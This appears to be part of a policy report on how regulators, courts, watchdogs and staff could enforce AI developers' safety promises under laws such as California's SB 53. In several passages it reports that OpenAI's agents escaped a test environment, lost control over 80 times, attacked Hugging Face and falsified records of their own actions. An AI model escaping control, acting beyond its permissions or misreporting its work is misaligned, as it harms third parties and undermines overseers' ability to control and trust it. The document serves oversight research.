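The FTC can still investigate a company's safety promises, because a false promise may deceive customers. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a probe it began that summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It isn't clear whether consumer complaints helped prompt the probe.

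The FTC could subpoena evidence that no user sees. But it usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order. The more likely result would be an order that sets conditions for the company's future conduct, with fines if it disobeys.

#### Lawsuits over chatbot harm

People who have been harmed can also sue, and a court has to deal with the claim. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety tests for its GPT-4o model into a single week. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. It introduced parental controls the month after the suit, though it was already under public pressure to protect teenagers.

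The family learned of the conversations from their son's phone. The hurried tests were already public because OpenAI employees had described them to The Washington Post a year earlier. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents that confirm or disprove such reports, but many cases settle before a trial makes the evidence public. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' claims over harm to teenagers, including one by the mother of a 14-year-old who had died, without a verdict on fault.

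State governments have more money for litigation than most families. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 in separate but coordinated cases. Many of their claims resemble those Meta settled in August over its treatment of teenagers. Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints at about the same time. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Florida's attorney general wants a law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes.

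| Route | Who can use it | Does it require a response? | Strongest likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 incident report | Anyone | No | The Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident |
| Complaint to a national EU authority | Anyone | Authority must take it into account | Action against a product |
| Complaint to the EU AI Office | Businesses that build on a model | No duty to open a case | Investigation of the developer |
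| Scientific panel alert | The panel | Commission may investigate | Withdrawal of the model, or a fine |
| FTC complaint | Anyone | No | Investigation and an order |
| Lawsuit | People who suffered harm | Yes, from a court | Compensation and internal documents |

### Why users rarely see a skipped test

All these routes work best after someone has been harmed. If a developer skips a test it promised to run and releases a model that happens to be safe, no user will notice the broken promise, and nobody will have suffered harm to complain or sue about.

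Even when users see a failure, they seldom know what caused it. In the earlier example, 5% of a developer's decisions broke a commitment. Suppose a user reports a dangerous answer, and such answers are three times as likely after a breach as after a proper decision. In every 100 decisions, the 5 breaches would then produce as many dangerous answers as 15 proper decisions, and the other 95 decisions were proper. The chance that the failure came from a breach is therefore 15 in 110, or about 14%. The report is useful because it raises the chance of a breach from 5% to 14%, but a regulator would still need the company's records to find out whether the failure came from one.

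Many users reporting the same failure would be stronger evidence that a model had changed. But their reports still couldn't show whether the company had broken a promise to test by skipping the test, or had run it properly and missed the problem.

### The Midas Project's allegation

Outsiders can spot a missing test much more easily when it leaves a gap in a published document. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the evidence, which came from OpenAI's own publications.

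In May OpenAI had published the framework that SB 53 requires, calling it the Frontier Governance Framework. In it, the company said it would assess each new model for four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The model would receive a risk tier from one to three in each category, and each tier called for particular safeguards. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full version in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the published safety reports for these models gave a tier in any category.

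OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under a different policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its existing practices meet the requirements of particular laws.

That reply is reasonable for cyberattacks, which the Preparedness Framework covers. OpenAI had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. The reply is weaker for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the framework contains no assessment of that danger. The allegation is also awkward for OpenAI because its agents had escaped a test environment weeks earlier.

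The missing tiers don't prove that OpenAI skipped the assessments, since it could have done them without publishing the results. But SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, so leaving out the tiers could itself be a breach. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, or $12 million if it counted the missing tier in each of the four categories separately for every release.

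The Midas Project did this without inside information or special access, because the rule was specific enough for an outsider to check and OpenAI had published the documents needed to check it. The public complaints in the Chinese pollution trial were similar in that anyone could look up the emissions data. If OpenAI's framework had promised only to "assess risks appropriately", the watchdog would have had no specific rule to compare with the company's conduct.

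No public ruling or penalty under SB 53 is known to have followed, and the Midas Project has no right to seek a penalty itself.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, did sue OpenAI, but over the Hugging Face attack and under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also states that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

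*California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation and court orders on how OpenAI tests its models. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000. It could be much larger if the court counted every misled customer. The orders may matter more than the penalty because they could require a specific repair, and SB 53 provides no procedure for requiring one.

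The case also shows how hard it can be for an official to get evidence. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. METR, which has no legal power, had received about 1,300 full transcripts from the company. OpenAI had good reason to treat them differently, because the Attorney General could use the documents against it in court, while METR had agreed to limit its questions and let the company redact its report.

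## How a scheme for AI developers could work, and where it could fail

Hugging Face could tell OpenAI about the attack because it was the victim. A skipped safety test is harder for any enforcement scheme to handle, because it has no victim unless something later goes wrong.

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco has promised, in the framework it published under SB 53, to test every new model for sabotage before staff use it widely. The test takes two weeks. A competitor has just released a strong model, so the head of research opens the new model to every research team, and thousands of AI agents running on it begin writing code. The evaluation team's schedule now lists the test as "deferred". Present law and company policy largely determine what would happen next.

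### Where present arrangements stop

Three people know that the test was skipped: the engineer who was due to run it, her manager and the head of research. Other staff probably assume that the model passed. Outsiders have no document to check, because a developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to a third party. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 also removed assessments of internally used models from public disclosure. The Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of those assessments instead. A summary need not mention a test that nobody ran, so an official would have to compare it with the framework to notice the gap.

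The engineer's job is to assess dangerous behaviour, so she is almost certainly a covered employee. She could use the company's anonymous channel, but her manager would easily guess who had written the report, and the directors might not see it for three months. She could also go to the Attorney General, directly or through the state's whistleblower hotline, and the law would protect her from retaliation. According to AGORA's copy of the Act, the Attorney General may pass her report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency. But the Act sets no deadline for passing it on or for answering her.

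To prove the breach, the Attorney General would have to show that the developer did not run the test before the model became available. The best evidence would be the test schedule, the message deferring the test, the time the model became available, and the absence of earlier results. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted copies of the documents they publish for five years, but it does not require them to keep test records. Managers could run the test late and leave its date vague.

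Illinois will require a better record from 2028. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, auditors must report material deviations from the law. The developer must publish a redacted version within 30 days of receiving the report, and keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. Because the audits are annual, one could still come eleven months after a skipped test.

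Under SB 53, no California official can inspect the logs on demand. The Attorney General can issue a subpoena, but he says OpenAI answered his mostly with public material. He could also ask a court to halt the use of the model under the unfair competition law he is using against OpenAI, though he would need evidence first. He puts the length of the Hugging Face attack at roughly two and a half days. If the untested model behaved the same way, a court order would probably come too late, and in practice only the developer can stop its agents in time.

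The penalty would be at most $1 million if the court counted one violation. Illinois allows up to $3 million for later violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. A developer at SB 53's revenue threshold would gain about $2.4 million by skipping a two-week test, on the earlier assumption that a head start is worth an eighth of the revenue for that period.

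### The same case with four additions

Suppose the developer's staff now elect safety representatives, who can read a register of every promised test. The register lists each test's name, the date it was due, the date someone ran it and the person who approved the model's use, but not the test questions or the model's answers. On Monday a representative sees that the model is in use but the register has no date for when someone ran the test. The representative asks the head of research to restrict the model, and he refuses. On Wednesday the representative issues an improvement notice, which requires the company to run the test and let only the evaluation team use the model until it has the result. If the company asks a government inspector to review the notice, the limit stays in place during the review.

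The power for a representative to issue a notice over a broken safety framework is an extrapolation from Australian workplace law. Existing proposals for AI are less specific or have a different purpose. The Center for Labor and Just Economy's *Worker Power and Voice in the AI Response* (2024) calls for workers to have "an active role in monitoring and assessing how AI is used", but it refers to AI that employers use in ordinary workplaces. An online post, *Unions for AI safety?*, suggests that a union across several AI companies could bargain for slower and more cautious development. Neither proposes giving representatives the power to issue such notices.

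Under the scheme, the engineer can also complain to a regulator, which must order the company that same day to preserve its records. The regulator then has five working days to begin an inspection or explain in writing why it will not. Ganz and Koch want California to adopt "timely response protocols" for whistleblowers' reports, and Beri and Baker want an office with enough staff to sort through them. The binding deadline is extrapolated from OSHA's practice for serious hazards. It would achieve little unless California also gave the regulator the power to inspect.

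Whistleblowing has usually been far slower than this. In the cases Beri and Baker studied, continuing wrongdoing with a known end date typically lasted about three years. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the problem within a year of discovering it, but even a few weeks would be too long for an untested model. The register is faster because it does not depend on one person overcoming their fear of speaking up.

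The third addition gives outside evaluators protected contact with staff. An evaluator who works inside the company asks several teams whether the new model has passed its tests. The engineer may answer without permission, because the company has agreed in writing that staff can discuss any commitment in the framework with evaluators. The evaluator then requests the test results and finds that there are none.

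Homewood and colleagues recommend several parts of this arrangement, including private interviews and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow. Ganz and Koch complain that legislators removed evaluators from SB 53's protections at the last minute, so a confidentiality agreement can stop an evaluator from warning a regulator or even the company's own board. Combining these ideas would protect both the employees being interviewed and the evaluators, and events at OpenAI suggest that both need it. Koch and his co-authors recall that Altman called employee-like access for evaluators "a great idea" less than three weeks before OpenAI dismissed Korbak, who had been a point of contact for an evaluator.

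Pooled user reports would not help at first, because nobody outside the company uses the model. They could help if its agents reached the internet. Koch and his co-authors list other incidents involving OpenAI's agents at a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and the websites of US government agencies. The operator of one site might see only strange traffic, while a body that collected reports from all of them could recognise a pattern. The regulator would have to open an inquiry after a set number of matching reports.

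Longpre's group has proposed a central body to share flaw reports among developers, but it has not proposed this trigger. The closest models are Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault, and the alerts from the EU's scientific panel. The online post *What if AI safety employees unionised* explains that Callisto keeps reports encrypted and contacts a lawyer only when enough people have named the same person.

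With these additions, the developer would lose use of the model on Wednesday and get it back after passing the test. Its head start would shrink from two weeks to about three days, and the value of that head start would fall from $2.4 million to roughly $510,000. A fine of $1 million would then deter the breach if the developer thought its chance of paying was above 51%. Without the notice, that fine would be too small even if detection were certain.

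### How far the workplace evidence carries over

An AI engineer who reports a skipped test mostly protects strangers, unlike a machinist who asks for a guard that may save her own hand. The Indonesian villagers in Olken's study acted against stolen wages but did much less about stolen gravel, which suggests that AI staff will need more encouragement to report than workers who face a hazard themselves.

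Staff equity could weaken their motives further. Homewood and colleagues cite a study in which people were dishonest as a group when they shared the reward, and a release that raises the share price rewards everyone who owns shares. A commenter on *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* thought, based on a few conversations, that staff at the major AI companies worried less about safety than their managers did. This evidence is thin, and the 1,200 signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" suggest the opposite. But it is a good reason to let representatives object to a skipped test but never excuse one.

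The effect of the scheme would also be much harder to measure than in factories, which have enough injuries for researchers to count. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and the scheme halves it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise from 90% to 95%, so ten years without one would be almost no evidence of whether the scheme worked. A regulator would have to count skipped and late tests instead, using random checks so that it did not mistake a lack of reports for compliance. This count would still miss tests that were run on time but badly designed.

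Because there are few AI developers, permanent inspectors are affordable, but a representative who angers one employer has few others to turn to. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviewers may also go easy on a large client whose business they need.

An inspector needs little technical skill to establish that a test has no results, but much more to judge whether a test was any good. Homewood and colleagues rate the large accounting firms low on AI expertise and specialist AI evaluators low on experience of compliance reviews, and suggest that the two work together. A new regulator could also build mixed teams, though it would have to compete with the developers for the specialists.

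The workplace studies offer the least guidance where AI agents do the work. If agents had scheduled the tests and opened access to the model, perhaps no person would have known that a test was missing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes technical records that could partly replace human witnesses. AI chips could log their own activity, or separate devices could intercept the data passing between chips and measure the chips' power use. Investigators could compare these records with what the developer said it had run.

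The proposals concern computations that run on thousands of chips for months, so they would detect heavy use of the new model more reliably than they would confirm that no small test had taken place. Much of the technology also needs more research. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the easiest methods to start now, but say that how well these work depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are. The register would at least need to be stored where the agents could not edit it, since METR found that OpenAI's agents falsified some records of their own actions.

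The workplace evidence supports protecting people who report and checking some decisions at random reasonably well. It supports the improvement notice much less, because none of the comparisons of committees isolated the effect of the power to issue one. It is unknown whether staff would use that power to interrupt work their employer considered urgent.

### Leaks

Each addition to the scheme lets more people see sensitive information. Homewood and colleagues describe an insider at Amazon Web Services who found a weakness during a security compliance review and later used it to access data stored by the bank Capital One.

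The best precaution is to give each person only the information their job requires. Representatives need dates and approvals, not the contents of tests. When a dispute depends on dangerous details, an inspector with a security clearance could read them in a secure room at the company. This answers most of the objection to giving inspectors access. Clearing elected representatives is more difficult, because a company that controlled the process could reject any candidate it disliked. An independent body would have to vet them and hear appeals.

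### False alarms

Inspecting every complaint could overwhelm a small regulator, as it did OSHA in the 1970s. In the earlier invented example, staff reported 39 decisions and were wrong about 19 of them. If each inspection took 300 hours, about ten times OSHA's average for complaints, the 39 would need nearly seven full-time inspectors. If the regulator first spent ten hours on each report and settled 15 of the mistaken ones by asking for a record, it would need between four and five. The savings from this triage are limited because most of the inspectors' time goes to the correct reports, which are worth inspecting.

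Pooled user reports need a trigger that rarely goes off by chance. Suppose ordinary malfunctions produce an average of two matching reports a month. A trigger of three reports would go off by chance in about one month out of three, and a trigger of eight about once in 75 years. Whoever runs the pool would also have to check that the eight reports came from eight different people, or a campaign group could set off the trigger. A high trigger makes the system slow, so the regulator should remain free to act on one well-documented report, such as Hugging Face's.

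### Obstruction

Representatives could use notices to pursue unrelated disputes. At Google DeepMind, for example, a representative who opposed military contracts might look for a late test on any model the armed forces wanted, as grounds for a notice. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that a group with full information finds it harder to justify a baseless attack. The rules could also limit such misuse by requiring each notice to cite a specific promise, and by cancelling it unless an inspector confirms it within five working days. A bad notice could still delay the developer by a week, which the developer would reasonably resent.

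Developers could also avoid notices by promising less, since SB 53 sets no minimum for the tests in a framework. *What if AI safety employees unionised* considers a related plan in which staff agree to resign together if their employer crosses certain lines. The paper predicts that an employer would look for ways to continue without technically crossing them.

Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing optional wording with promises that say what the company will do under stated conditions. Such promises make breaches easier to prove, but they also give cautious company lawyers more reason to object. The only convincing answer to that objection is a legal minimum that includes testing before internal use. Without that minimum, the four additions could weaken frameworks.

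### A committee used as cover

A company could point to its elected representatives whenever anyone questioned its safety record, while giving them an incomplete register and no time to read it. Management can already reshape internal safety bodies as it likes. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that Google decided to move a team of about 90 people working on AI responsibility into the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared the move would make the team less independent and less able to identify risks. Management could not reassign elected representatives so easily, but it could ignore them, as happened to New York State's safety committees.

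Random checks are the best defence. Suppose a developer makes 200 decisions a year that its framework covers, and an inspector examines 20 at random. The inspector has a 10% chance of finding a single hidden breach, and about a 41% chance of finding at least one if the company hides five. When an inspector finds a breach that no representative raised, the regulator should ask whether the representatives lacked access, expertise or the confidence to object. The regulator could also publish the number of notices and how long the company took to comply, so that outsiders don't take the committee's existence as proof that it works.

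The inspector would need to check that the list of 200 decisions was complete. Records of when each model became available, or the chip records that Baker and colleagues propose, could reveal decisions the company had left out.

### What needs a new law

A willing company could create much of this scheme by agreement, but no contract between private parties can oblige a regulator to act.

| Addition | What an agreement could create | What needs a law |
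|---|---|---|
| Staff representatives | Elections, access to the register and a promise to obey notices | Review of notices by a government inspector, and the same powers at companies that refuse to agree |
| Complaints with a deadline | Nothing binding on the regulator, though it could set its own target | A duty to respond and a power to inspect |
| Protected contact with evaluators | Permission for staff to talk, and for evaluators to warn the board or a regulator | Protection from retaliation where the company has not agreed to it, and limits on confidentiality agreements |
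| Pooled user reports | A database run by a university or non-profit | A duty to open an inquiry when enough reports match |

In the United States, a company that set up the representatives itself could break federal labour law, which forbids employers to dominate an organisation that deals with them over working conditions. In 1993 the National Labor Relations Board ruled against safety committees at the chemical company DuPont on this ground. The rule might not cover a body concerned only with dangers to the public, but it would be legally safer for staff to run the elections themselves.

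At DeepMind, recognition could give the unions a way to ask for the register, though management could still refuse. According to Steinhorn, organisers hope that more than half of the London office will vote.

A regulator can sometimes obtain new terms from a developer without a new statute. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's Attorney General that let it restructure on certain conditions. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, one condition required the non-profit OpenAI Foundation to appoint another director who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board. OpenAI did so about six weeks before the deadline, bringing the number of such directors to two out of 11. The campaign argues that this met the condition's minimum but not its intent. A settlement of California's present lawsuit could provide for staff representatives or protected contact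 with evaluators, but it would bind only OpenAI and would need equally precise terms.

Legislators could adapt Illinois's frontier AI safety law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and notes that covered employees can use the state attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. An amendment could require auditors to interview staff representatives and examine a random sample of decisions.

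San Francisco could not create the scheme for the developers based there, because SB 53 overrides new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The state or Congress would have to create it. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If such a contract required immediate use of the untested model, the state might be unable to enforce the developer's promise to test it first.
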